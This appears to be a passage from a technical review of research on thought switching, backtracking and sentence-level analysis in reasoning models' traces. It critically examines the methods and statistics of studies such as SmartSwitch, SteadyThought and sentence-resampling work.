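A better stopping rule helps a model that already has its answer. The January 2025 study of underthinking left open whether a model that failed would have succeeded if it had stayed with a thought it dropped. Wrong responses contain more thought switches than right ones, but there are at least three possible explanations for this.

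One explanation is that switching loses good ideas, which is the original meaning of underthinking. Another is that hard problems cause both the switching and the failure. A model that can't find a workable approach tries many and then fails, and none of those it dropped would have worked. The last is that a failed attempt may mislead the reasoning after it, because a language model bases each new token on everything it has written so far.

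Each of these could be true of some traces. They differ mainly in what should happen when a researcher alters the trace.

| Explanation | If the researcher deletes the abandoned thought | If the model has to continue it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching loses good ideas | No gain, because useful work goes too | More right answers than from a fresh start |
| Hard problems cause both | No more gain than from any equal step back | About as many right answers as from a fresh start |
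| Failed attempts mislead | More gain than from any equal step back | No clear prediction |

### Switching rates in 2026 models

The basic observation also holds for newer models. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) built HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved, with programs that check proposed answers. They measured how often open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 switch strategy. Each model switched at a higher rate on harder problems, and weaker models switched more often than stronger ones. Because this is a rate rather than a total, longer traces don't automatically raise it.

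Both patterns are to be expected if difficulty drives switching, since the same problem is harder for a weaker model. They would also appear if weaker models were worse at recognising a good idea. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because each model attempted each problem only once, so there are no right and wrong responses from the same model to the same problem to compare.

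Its comparison of right and wrong responses is weaker still. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens when right and 63,000 when wrong, GLM 5.1 averaged 18,200 and 62,100, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 43,500 and 59,200. But the averages for right responses come from only six problems solved, three by DeepSeek, two by GLM and one by Kimi. All six were among the ten problems that humans had already solved, which were the easiest in the set.

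### Early repairs and late bursts

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) sampled far more responses per problem, with 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They studied where in a trace the model reconsiders its work. Each non-empty line counts as one segment. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scores each segment for how strongly the segment retracts, revisits or redoes something earlier. A segment that scores above a threshold is a backtrack. Backtracks are a broader category than thought switches because they include redoing a calculation within the same approach. Backtracks that start within 500 words of each other form a burst.

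The table gives results for a threshold of 50 out of 100. The positions of the first backtrack are approximate.

| | 2024, right | 2024, wrong | 2025, right | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Traces with a backtrack | 80.0% | 98.8% | 83.5% | 98.5% |
| Median position of the first, in words | 2,500 | 3,500 | 2,100 | 3,500 |
| Bursts of two or more, per trace | 1.21 | 3.99 | 1.42 | 3.36 |
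| Segments in the last 5% that backtrack | 1.7% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that a trace can still succeed after an early, isolated repair, while backtracks that recur and cluster late are associated with failure. The first claim is well supported. Four out of five correct traces contain at least one backtrack, so a rule that treated any backtrack as a sign of failure would misclassify most correct traces.

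The second half is harder to interpret because these figures pool the traces from all the problems in a year, so the wrong traces come disproportionately from the harder ones. (The per-question breakdowns are in the appendices.) Length also accounts for most of the threefold difference in bursts. Dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives about 0.21 bursts per 1,000 words in right traces and 0.27 in wrong ones for 2024, and 0.22 and 0.23 for 2025. This calculation is rough, and it ignores that the bursts in wrong traces are also larger.

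To remove the effect of length, the study also divides every trace into 20 equal parts and compares the same part of right and wrong traces. Wrong traces still backtrack several times as often in the last part, but right and wrong traces end for different reasons. A right trace usually ends soon after the model settles on an answer, so its last 5% is mostly a conclusion with little backtracking. A wrong trace may end because the model has no more approaches to try or has reached its length limit. Late backtracking may therefore only show that the model hadn't yet found an answer. The first backtrack comes early in right traces for a similar reason, since a 5,000-word trace can't contain a backtrack at word 8,000.

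Burst structure also doesn't predict failure better than length does. Keeping only traces of up to 10,000 words raised accuracy to 82.9% on the 2024 problems and 68.0% on the 2025 problems, while a filter based on bursts reached 77.8% and 68.0% after discarding slightly more traces. The burst-based rules do much better than very short length limits, but the scoring seems to exaggerate this advantage. With a limit of 2,000 words, the reported accuracies are 10.0% and 6.7%, exactly three and two problems out of 30, which suggests that a problem counts as failed when all its traces exceed the limit, even though no wrong answers remain either.

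The same asymmetry appeared in two other models and on two other sets of problems. It was weaker on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3-8B's correct traces averaged 0.66 bursts and its incorrect ones 0.89, again at a threshold of 50.

### Drawing the trace as a graph

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) mainly compare responses to the same problem. In September 2025 they tested ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b, on 300 American competition problems from a collection called HARP and on all of GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question 16 times.

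They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, turn each trace into a graph. The prompt asks for one node per distinct reasoning step, beginning with the problem statement and ending with the final answer. An arrow runs from step A to step B if B uses something from A. When the model abandons an approach and starts another, the new branch must grow from the last step that both share, not from the dead end. Claude colours successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. The failed-step fraction is then

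$$\mathrm{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

For example, a trace might consist of the problem statement, two steps of an abandoned approach, three steps of a successful one and the final answer. Two of these seven nodes failed, so the fraction is 2/7, or 29%. Unlike the underthinking score, the fraction doesn't depend on how many tokens each step takes.

"Failed" here means abandoned by the model, not mathematically wrong. If a model follows a mistaken approach to a wrong answer, every step can be blue. A sound approach that the model drops too early will be pink. The fraction therefore mixes hopeless attempts with the promising ones that matter for underthinking. All the graphs were valid code, but Feng and colleagues report no human check of the colours. They did check another set of labels, which separate progress from review, and found 90% agreement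 with human readers.

To control for question difficulty, they subtract each question's average failed-step fraction from that of each response, do the same for correctness (1 or 0), and correlate the two remainders. This way, a correlation can't appear merely because models fail less on easy questions. They leave out questions that a model always or never answers correctly. A lower failed-step fraction went with a higher chance of being right for all ten models on both sets, and the link was strongest on the harder mathematics problems. Shorter traces and less review also tended to go with right answers, but less consistently. For Claude on mathematics, more review went with more right answers.

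The consistency across ten models is impressive, but a statistically significant link can still be weak. With 2,000 responses, a correlation as small as 0.05 would pass the usual significance test.

This result rules out differences between problems as an explanation, but not luck within a problem. As with the thought counts, a model that happens to try a workable idea first can stop there, while one that doesn't adds more failed steps. Correct responses will then have a lower fraction of failed steps even if those steps did no harm. Feng and colleagues also found that the depth of the first failed step had little or no relation to correctness, which is equally consistent with this explanation and theirs.

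They then sampled 64 responses to each problem in AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond and kept the one with the lowest fraction. On AIME, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice, a larger gain than choosing by length or by the amount of review. The selector is useful because it needs no answer key, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which drew the graphs, was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics.

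Feng and colleagues present this as evidence of cause. I think the argument fails, or at least the label is wrong, because choosing a response doesn't change anything inside it. A doctor who picks out the patients without a fever will find that more of them are healthy, but that doesn't show that fever causes disease. The selection test confirms that the fraction predicts correctness among responses to the same problem, which the correlation had already shown.

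### Deleting failed branches

Their other experiment does change the trace. They took 80 wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, all to HARP problems, and had Claude mark where each failed branch begins. They then let the original model continue from three versions of the trace:

- the text up to the end of the failed branch;
- the text up to the start of the branch, so that the branch is gone;
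- the same shortened text plus a brief summary of the failed branch.

They did this for the first and last failed branches in each trace, with eight continuations each time and no token limit. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Branch | Kept | Deleted | Replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
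| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model backtracks.

The gains are large enough to be real, but the experiment uses only traces that ended wrong, and this selection alone could produce much of the effect. At any point in a trace, the model has some chance of finishing with the right answer, and that chance rises or falls as it writes. Across all traces, the rises and falls cancel out, because the chance at any point is the average over everything the model might write next. In traces that ended wrong, they can't cancel, because the chance starts above zero and ends at zero. Restarting from an earlier point will therefore tend to raise accuracy, whatever the deleted text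 contained.

A hypothetical model shows how large this effect can be. It tries up to three independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of working, and guesses wrongly if all three fail. Its chance of success is 27% before the first attempt, 19% after one failure, and 10% after two. Deleting the latest failed attempt gives the model back one try, which raises its accuracy by 8 or 9 points even though nothing in the failed text misleads it. That gain is about as large as in three of the four real comparisons.

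The summaries offer some evidence against this explanation. A summary still records that an approach failed, so if failures merely used up tries, replacing the text with one should help little. For R1, it helped nearly as much as deletion, by 7.3 points compared with 8.5 at the first branch and 12.9 compared with 14.0 at the last. This suggests that the failed text itself hurt performance, through either its content or its length. The results for gpt-oss-120b are mixed, since the summary gave most of the gain at the last branch but only 1.5 of 8.4 points at the first.

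The first version ends with the failed steps, possibly before the model has written that it is abandoning the attempt. Some continuations may therefore continue the failed attempt, which is different from being misled by one the model has already rejected.

The paper doesn't report the effect of deleting an equally long stretch of *successful* steps from the same traces, which would show how much of the gain comes from going back. It also doesn't report running the deletion on right responses, which would remove the selection effect. Nor does it compare the results with the model's accuracy from the question alone, which could be estimated from the 16 responses per question. If R1 solves these problems about 29% of the time from scratch, deleting the first failed branch has only returned it to its starting accuracy.

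Deleting abandoned approaches does not test whether they were any good. An abandoned approach could hurt the model's later reasoning and still have been worth finishing. Testing whether it was worth finishing requires making the model continue it.

### SmartSwitch: telling the model to go deeper

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced SmartSwitch, which intervenes while the model is writing. It detects phrases such as "Alternatively" or "Let me try another approach", then scores the preceding thought using a process reward model, a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. If the score exceeds 0.7, SmartSwitch erases the switch, inserts a sentence saying that the idea is promising and should be explored further, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per problem. Unlike the switching penalty, SmartSwitch discourages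 only switches that seem to abandon a promising thought.

In one example, QwQ-32B has to find a sum of arcs on a circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides. Its first thought ends with the remark that properties of the nine-point circle, a standard circle through those midpoints, might be useful. Without SmartSwitch, the model drops this idea for coordinate geometry, goes through 126 thoughts in 31,812 tokens and gives a wrong answer. With SmartSwitch, the remark scores 0.711, the model pursues it, and it reaches the right answer of 336 degrees in 22,580 tokens. The example closely fits the idea of underthinking, but a single pair of runs can't show that the intervention led to the right answer.

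On AIME 2024, the reported accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% using the switching penalty and 29.0% using a prompt to explore each idea thoroughly. On AIME 2025, five models gained between 10 and 23 points. Average length on AIME 2024 fell for four of the five.

The paper's own test of the 0.7 threshold makes these gains hard to trust. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

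| Threshold | R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 14B | R1-Distill 32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

With a threshold of 0.70, the five models average 69.4%, compared with 61.2% without intervention. At 0.71 they average 56.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right value is crucial, but the drop on either side of 0.70 is hard to explain. The scores printed in their examples all lie between 0.705 and 0.712, so a threshold of 0.71 would block most of those interventions. Accuracy should then be close to the level without intervention, not far below it. A lower threshold might spend the three allowed interventions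 on worse thoughts, but neither effect explains why 0.69 and 0.71 give identical accuracy for all five models.

A simpler explanation is that the results are noisy and 0.70 happened to score best on the test problems themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe every accuracy as an average over 32 responses per problem. Yet all ten SmartSwitch results on the two AIME sets correspond to a whole number of problems solved out of 30, and an average over 32 runs would do so only about once in 32 times. If the results come from single runs, the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 is about three problems. Zhang and colleagues also report that, on the same set, SmartSwitch turned 20% of the 14-billion-parameter model's failures into successes, or about two of the 30 problems, and none of its successes into failures.

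In a control where SmartSwitch intervened at every switch, without consulting the reward model, accuracy on AIME 2025 went from 20.0% to 18.9%. Telling the model to continue every abandoned thought didn't help, as one would expect if most of those thoughts were not worth continuing. Accuracy rose to a reported 36.7% with SmartSwitch's chosen reward model but was between 21.1% and 24.8% with three others, so most of the gain depends on that one reward model. The reward model also brings in outside knowledge, so even a reliable gain would show only that a model does better with good guidance, not that it could have found the solution alone.

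### SteadyThought: making the model finish its own thought

SteadyThought (October 2026) works without the adviser. Peng and colleagues find switches by marker words or by a jump in the model's uncertainty. They set the uncertainty threshold for each model so that at least 80% of the detected boundaries in a sample were real changes of direction, as judged mostly by humans. They then give the same model the question and one thought, without the thoughts before it, and have it continue to a final answer. They count the thought as promising if the answer is right.

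To keep the model on one line of thought, they make a long list of words almost impossible for it to write, including "wait", "but", "however", "check", "again", "now" and "maybe". This restricts the model much more than the switching penalty does. It also prevents ordinary self-correction, so a good thought may fail the test because the model couldn't fix a small mistake.

This method fits the meaning of underthinking better than the January 2025 assessor does, because the model has to finish its own thought without seeing the answer. The researchers use the answer key only to mark the result.

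Peng and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,051 olympiad-level problems with each of four models. The responses contained about 13 to 15 thoughts on average. Between 11.6% and 13.8% of all thoughts passed the test and were short enough to use for training. The test also missed some viable thoughts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified about 8% of a sample of the discarded thoughts as potentially viable. Counting these as viable for Qwen3-8B raises the share of viable thoughts to roughly 19%.

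For these models and problems, about four in five thoughts appeared unproductive in the test, so most switches were probably justified. But a response with 14 thoughts would still contain two or three that the model might have finished, so some switches may reflect real underthinking.

### What the model could do from the question alone

A right answer after a thought doesn't mean that the thought helped, because the model may be able to solve the problem from the question alone. If it can do so 80% of the time, about 80% of uninformative thoughts, such as restatements of the question, will pass the test.

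Measuring a thought's contribution requires two numbers:

$$\text{contribution of } T_i = P(\text{correct}\mid Q, T_i) - P(\text{correct}\mid Q)$$

where $Q$ is the question and $T_i$ is the thought. Both probabilities should come from the same model under the same ban on switching. Three invented cases show why the first number alone isn't enough.

| Case | From the question alone | With the thought | Contribution |
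|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, empty thought | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Medium problem, misleading thought | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Hard problem, good thought | 10% | 60% | +50 points |

When each thought gets one continuation, the empty thought is more likely to pass than the good one, and the misleading thought passes 40% of the time. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a question-only baseline.

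The omission matters most for SteadyThought, which identifies promising thoughts by whether the model can finish them. The 80% case can't be typical, because if the models could solve most of these problems from scratch under the same conditions, far more than 14% of thoughts should have passed, unless the length filter removed a great many. But an average of 12% could still come entirely from easy problems. If a model always solved one problem in eight and never solved the rest, about 12% of thoughts would pass even if no thought had any effect. The published figures don't show whether the passes were spread over many problems or concentrated in a few that the model could solve anyway.

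SmartSwitch uses the reward model to identify promising thoughts, and its comparison with normal runs already accounts for the reasoning model's ordinary accuracy. But it doesn't test restarting as an alternative. When the reward model rates a thought as promising, the researchers could erase both the thought and the switch, then have the reasoning model start again from the question. If restarting worked as well as exploring the thought further, the benefit would come from having another try.

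### What training on finished thoughts changes

Peng and colleagues use the promising thoughts to build training pairs. Both responses in a pair start with the question and the promising thought. The preferred response continues with the model's own uninterrupted completion, and the rejected one continues with the rest of the original response, including its later switches. Training then targets the point where the two diverge and not the reasoning before it. Methods that assign credit to separate stretches of a trace are also meant to target training in this way.

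The table compares the trained models and the switching penalty with the original models. Each figure is an average over MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and a set of 400 programming problems.

| Model | Tokens, SteadyThought | Accuracy, SteadyThought | Tokens, penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −30.0% | +1.85 points | −1.3% | +0.50 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −34.5% | +4.00 points | −1.2% | +1.75 points |
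| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −19.3% | +2.30 points | −0.1% | +1.20 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −20.4% | +2.93 points | +0.8% | +0.05 points |

SteadyThought did better on both accuracy and token use for all four models. The accuracy difference is less clear than the token difference because Qwen3-8B's gain depends on the programming set, where its baseline looks unusually poor. On the three mathematics sets alone, Qwen3-8B gained about 1.5 points.

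The gains are also largest on the benchmarks with the longest responses. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and by 2.9 to 11.4 on programming, but changed by only −0.4 to 2.0 on MATH500 and GSM8K. Peng and colleagues stopped every response at 14,336 tokens, and the original models averaged between 9,000 and 11,300 tokens on AIME. As with APR training, part of the gain may therefore come from more responses finishing within the limit.

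Two checks address the worry that the training only suppresses certain words or makes the model unable to abandon a bad idea. The training used English problems, but it also shortened responses to Chinese mathematics problems by 38% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 58% for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy gains of 3.5 and 2.4 points. Suppressing English marker words alone wouldn't be expected to have this effect. In the second check, the researchers made the models continue from first thoughts that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged wrong. After training, the smaller model recovered 20.3% of the time, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B recovered 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5%. The trained models can still leave a bad idea, though the token limit may have helped here too.

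Training only on the preferred, uninterrupted completions, without the rejected ones, didn't work as well. AIME accuracy fell from 27.5% to 20.8% for the smaller model and from 62.1% to 60.8% for Qwen3-8B, although responses became much shorter. Examples of persistence weren't enough, and training also seems to have required the contrast with what the models would otherwise have written.

That contrast can also arise when no idea is lost, because the procedure, as described, doesn't require the original response to be wrong. If a thought already contains the answer and the model then rechecks it five times, training on the pair teaches the model to stop checking, which reduces overthinking. In the one trace that Peng and colleagues print to illustrate their method, Qwen3-8B has to find three coefficients, and the right answer is (6, 31, −1). In its third thought it is already checking "the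 values I found", starting with 6, and in its tenth it tests all three correct values. It never settles on them and reaches the token limit in its eleventh thought without giving an answer. The trained model gives the right answer after four thoughts and 7,413 tokens.

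## June 2025 to May 2026: sentence-level units compared with attempts

Making a model finish an abandoned thought can show that the thought was viable, but not which sentence in it mattered. Several studies from June 2025 onwards analyze individual sentences instead. Most label each sentence by its function, such as planning, computing or checking. One also replaces single sentences and measures how the final answer changes.

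### The robe trace, sentence by sentence

R1's trace for the robe problem has 40 sentences, counting each quotation as part of the sentence around it. They fall into the same five stretches as before, with two thoughts and four or five solutions. The table sorts the sentences in each stretch by function. "Set up" means restating or interpreting the problem, "check" means questioning or confirming something earlier, and "comment" means expressing only doubt or confidence.

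| Stretch | Set up | Plan | Compute | Check | Comment | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so" | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| "Wait, let me make sure" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| "But, hold on" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| "Alternatively" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "I think I'm confident now" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

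Unlike the solution count, the labels show that R1 does all its planning in the first stretch and that the later solutions are mostly checks followed by a line or two of arithmetic.

But the labels don't show repetition. R1 writes "Total is 3" twice, and both sentences get the same label as the one that first reached 3. Seven of the eleven computing sentences redo a sum that R1 had already finished. The "check" label also doesn't show whether a check repeats an earlier solution or examines something new. Finding that out requires comparing the check with the text before it.

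A solution count doesn't show which sentence determined the answer. In this trace it was probably the thirteenth, "I think it means half of the blue fiber's amount", because the remaining steps follow from it. If R1 had taken "half that much" to mean half of the total, the white fiber would have equalled the blue and the answer would have been 4. This is only a guess from reading the trace, and testing it would require making R1 write something else at that point.

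### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues ran this kind of test on their 20 traces. They chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They had the model write the rest of the trace 100 times from the start of every sentence. The average trace had 144 sentences, so it required about 14,400 continuations.

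They then compared the final answers when the model kept a sentence $S_i$ with those when it wrote a different sentence $T_i$ in its place:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the sentence kept, $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer with it replaced, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two answer distributions differ. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same as the original, because swapping in a paraphrase doesn't test whether the sentence mattered. The estimate becomes unreliable when few replacements differ in meaning. This would probably happen with the thirteenth sentence of the robe trace, since R1 would rarely generate a different interpretation of such an easy problem.

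Sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty (including backtracking) changed the final answer most. Sentences that compute, recall facts or check earlier work changed it less. The pattern for planning, uncertainty, computation and fact recall also held in an 8-billion-parameter model.

When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, as several 2026 studies of redundancy do, sentences that performed computations mattered most. A forced answer shows what the model can answer at that point, while resampling also captures how a sentence affects what the model does later. A plan may determine the outcome before the model can give the answer.

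One of their traces shows the difference. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The accuracy of the continuations falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 (counting from 0), then jumps at sentence 13, where the model writes "Alternatively" and proposes converting the number to decimal. The accuracy of forced answers doesn't show this jump. Bogdan and colleagues print five other sentences that the model wrote at the same point, and only the two that also began converting the whole number led to the right answer.

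Sentence 13 is a thought switch, and here switching helped. The importance score alone wouldn't reveal this, because it has no sign. If there are only two possible answers, a sentence that raises the share of right answers from 20% to 80% scores 0.83, and so does one that lowers it from 80% to 20%. So the finding that backtracking sentences are important doesn't show whether they help or hurt, but comparing accuracy before and after each one does.

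Bogdan and colleagues' finding that self-checking sentences have low importance only covers checks made while the answer was still uncertain. They left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and most redundant checks would come after that point.

The self-checking label also covers only a small part of the checking. In the binary-digits trace, the model rechecks its conversion in sentences 46 to 63. Of these 18 sentences, only the one that announces the recheck has the self-checking label, while ten have the computation label. A low score for self-checking sentences is therefore weak evidence of the value of a whole recheck.

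Resampling can also show what sets off a series of checks. In one incorrect trace, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s are needed to print the page numbers 1 to 488. It gets 187 − 98 = 89, then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raises the probability of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points each. The right answer is 90, because the units place has 49 fours and the model counted 48. In one of the later checks, the model rechecks the fours in the hundreds place, which it had already counted correctly.

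### Labelling sentences by function

Two studies took their labels from research on how people solve mathematics problems. In 1985, Alan Schoenfeld divided recordings of students thinking aloud into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied his categories to 38 R1 responses to problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. Human annotators gave each of the 3,087 sentences one of seven labels.

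The paper labels paragraphs as well as sentences because a model that is checking an answer also plans and computes along the way, a problem the paper calls "Plan during Verify". The "General" label covers the initial attempt, and later paragraphs are usually labelled "Explore" or "Verify". These paragraph labels keep some of the larger structure that sentence labels lose.

They also tested whether a language model could do the labelling. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human label for 80.5% of the test sentences, but it labelled 28.4% of sentences as verification, while the human annotators labelled 20.3%. A measure of overthinking based on its labels would therefore overstate the amount of checking by about 40%.

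In December 2025, an overlapping team extended the method to 15 models and 410,991 sentences in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They added an "Answer" label, used GPT-5 for labelling and dropped the paragraph labels to make the method easier to scale. Verification made up 9% to 12% of tokens from reasoning models with visible traces and 3% to 5% from conventional models.

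Chen and colleagues found that about half of an average R1 response to a MATH500 problem came after the first correct answer. The December study's shares are smaller partly because its problems were harder, and hard problems leave less text after the first answer. The sentence-level unit also lowers the shares, because any arithmetic that the model redoes during a recheck counts as "Implement" and not as "Verify", so the 9% to 12% does not estimate how much text is redundant.

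Li, Fan and colleagues also examined overthinking by comparing a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with three versions trained to reason more briefly. The table gives average tokens per response.

| Version | All tokens | Analyze | Implement | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,897 | 2,666 | 3,404 | 1,131 |
| L1 | 2,437 | 447 | 829 | 170 |
| ThinkPrune | 4,054 | 841 | 1,597 | 339 |
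| Arora and Zanette's method | 5,312 | 1,505 | 1,960 | 528 |

They conclude that such methods suppress checking selectively instead of shortening everything equally. The figures partly support this, since L1 cut verification by 85% and the whole response by 75%. However, verification accounts for only 13% of the tokens L1 removed, and the labels don't show whether the removed checks were redundant.

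*Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues, October 2025) describes a trace as a finite-state machine, in which each step is in one of six states and the next state depends only on the current one. The scheme is poorly suited to measuring either overthinking or underthinking. A single state, "augment", covers planning, trying another approach and double-checking, so a thought switch and a recheck can look identical. Neighbouring sentences that share a state are merged. The scheme also allows the conclusion state only at the end of the trace, so an interim answer has no state of its own.

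The paper reports that longer sequences of states go with higher accuracy, especially in mathematics. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium increased its average sequence on AIME 2025 from 30 states to 216 and its accuracy from 43.3% to 67%. But Phi-4-reasoning reached 73.3% with only 172 states. Like the number of tokens, the number of states doesn't distinguish useful reasoning from repetition.

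In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) derived their categories from 44,662 traces they collected from 12 models, rather than choosing them in advance. They found the three-word openings that recur across many traces and subjects, and grouped them by meaning into seven "operators", including inferring, hypothesising and backtracking. Each unit runs from one common opening to the next, so it can contain several sentences.

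On easy problems, the share of operators that move the solution forward exceeded the share of reflective ones by 44.2 percentage points in correct traces but only 7.5 points in incorrect ones. On hard problems, the gap was 30.4 points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee, Queen and Zou conclude that reflection harms performance on easy problems and may help on hard ones. But misreading an easy problem could lead a model both to reflect more and to fail more, without the reflection causing the failure. Their evidence that reflection helps on hard problems comes mainly from the balance between hypothesising and inferring, not from reflective operators as a whole.

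Their most useful result for studying underthinking comes from having Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 1,294 backtracking events in GPQA traces by the size of the revision. The reasoning model rechecked a single calculation or claim in 85.4% of them, reopened one part of the problem in 12.8%, and replaced its strategy in only 1.6%, so a backtracking label rarely marks a thought switch. Strategy changes also made up 1.6% of hypothesising events, which include openings such as "alternatively perhaps", but that is only three of 192. Some of the 21 switching tokens per response that Wang and colleagues counted for QwQ-32B-Preview on GPQA may likewise have marked small revisions, although the models and word lists differ.

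### Grouping sentences into attempts

One could try to recover attempts from sentence labels by starting a new attempt at each checking sentence if the current attempt already contains a computation. This rule gives four attempts for the robe trace, which matches the number of solutions before the closing restatement.

But one boundary is in the wrong place. The sentence "So, 2 + 1 is indeed 3" completes the second solution, but the rule assigns it to the third because "indeed" makes it a check. If the sentence counts as a computation instead, the boundary moves two sentences later to the correct place, "But, hold on". The rule also can't recover the two thoughts, because the labels don't distinguish the doubt that begins with "Alternatively" from earlier doubts.

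The rule does worse on the binary-digits trace. With the published labels, it finds only two attempts, divided at sentence 46, and the first contains both the wrong solution of 20 bits and the correct one of 19. If planning sentences could also start new attempts, the rule would separate these two solutions, but it would split the correct one into three pieces because some planning sentences introduce individual steps, such as "Let me compute each term."

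Paragraph labels still show where the first attempt ends, but they might not mark the second solution as a new attempt. The model introduces its decimal conversion as a way "to cross-verify" the first answer, so an annotator could reasonably label all of it "Verify", even though it produces the first correct answer.

A more reliable grouping also requires knowing whether each sentence states an answer to the whole problem and which earlier sentences it uses. The function labels don't show whether a sentence states such an answer; in the binary-digits trace, for example, the sentences that first give 20 bits and 19 bits both count as computation. Bogdan and colleagues did ask for links to earlier sentences in their labelling prompt. These links could show that the decimal conversion starts again from the problem and doesn't build on the first solution. Deciding whether two such routes use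 the same method would still require comparing their content, as Chen and colleagues did when they clustered solutions.

Grouping sentences into attempts also discards information. For example, labeling sentences 13 to 41 "the second solution, 19 bits, correct" omits the fact that sentence 13 was the turning point.

### Choosing a unit

| | Solution | Thought | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable question | How often does the model return to an answer it already has? | Does the model leave an approach that would have worked? | What is the model doing at this point, and does the step change the outcome? |
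| Checking the boundaries | People confirm that the text presents an answer | People judge whether the approach changed | Punctuation sets most boundaries, so people check the labels |
| Assigning correctness | Grade the stated answer | Have the model finish the thought and grade the result | Compare success rates with and without the sentence |
| Possible intervention | Stop after it, or cut training traces there | Delete it, or make the model continue it | Replace it, or stop later text from drawing on it |

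Sentence boundaries are easy to find but partly arbitrary. In their transcript, for example, Bogdan and colleagues count "So, the number is:" and the formula after it as two sentences. The labels need more checking than the boundaries. Researchers often measure agreement between two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when the sets match. GPT-5's labels had a kappa of 0.83 against human labels on 7,067 sentences in the December 2025 study, and GPT-4.1's had 0.76 in the September one. Shahariar and colleagues report 0.89 from a review of 10% of their labels.

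In *ReasonOps*, three language models assigned held-out passages to the right operator 70% to 76% of the time. One of those models had also helped choose the number of operators, so its agreement is not fully independent. In the October 2025 study of reflections, the people who checked candidate answers agreed with the extractor in 94.1% of cases. It seems easier to judge whether a line presents an answer than to judge what function a sentence has.

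Most sentences can't be right or wrong in the way a solution can. "Let me compute each term", for example, contains no claim that could be graded. Even a sentence with a correct calculation may belong to a wrong solution. Five times four is 20, but a solution that concludes from this that the number has 20 bits is wrong.

Sentence labels can still help predict whether a whole trace is right. Given one right and one wrong trace for the same problem, a classifier using only the sequence of operators ranked the right one higher about 70% of the time, compared with about 55% for trace length. But the comparison pooled traces from all 12 models, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the stronger ones. Operators and opening phrases together were enough to identify which model had written a trace 79.9% of the time.

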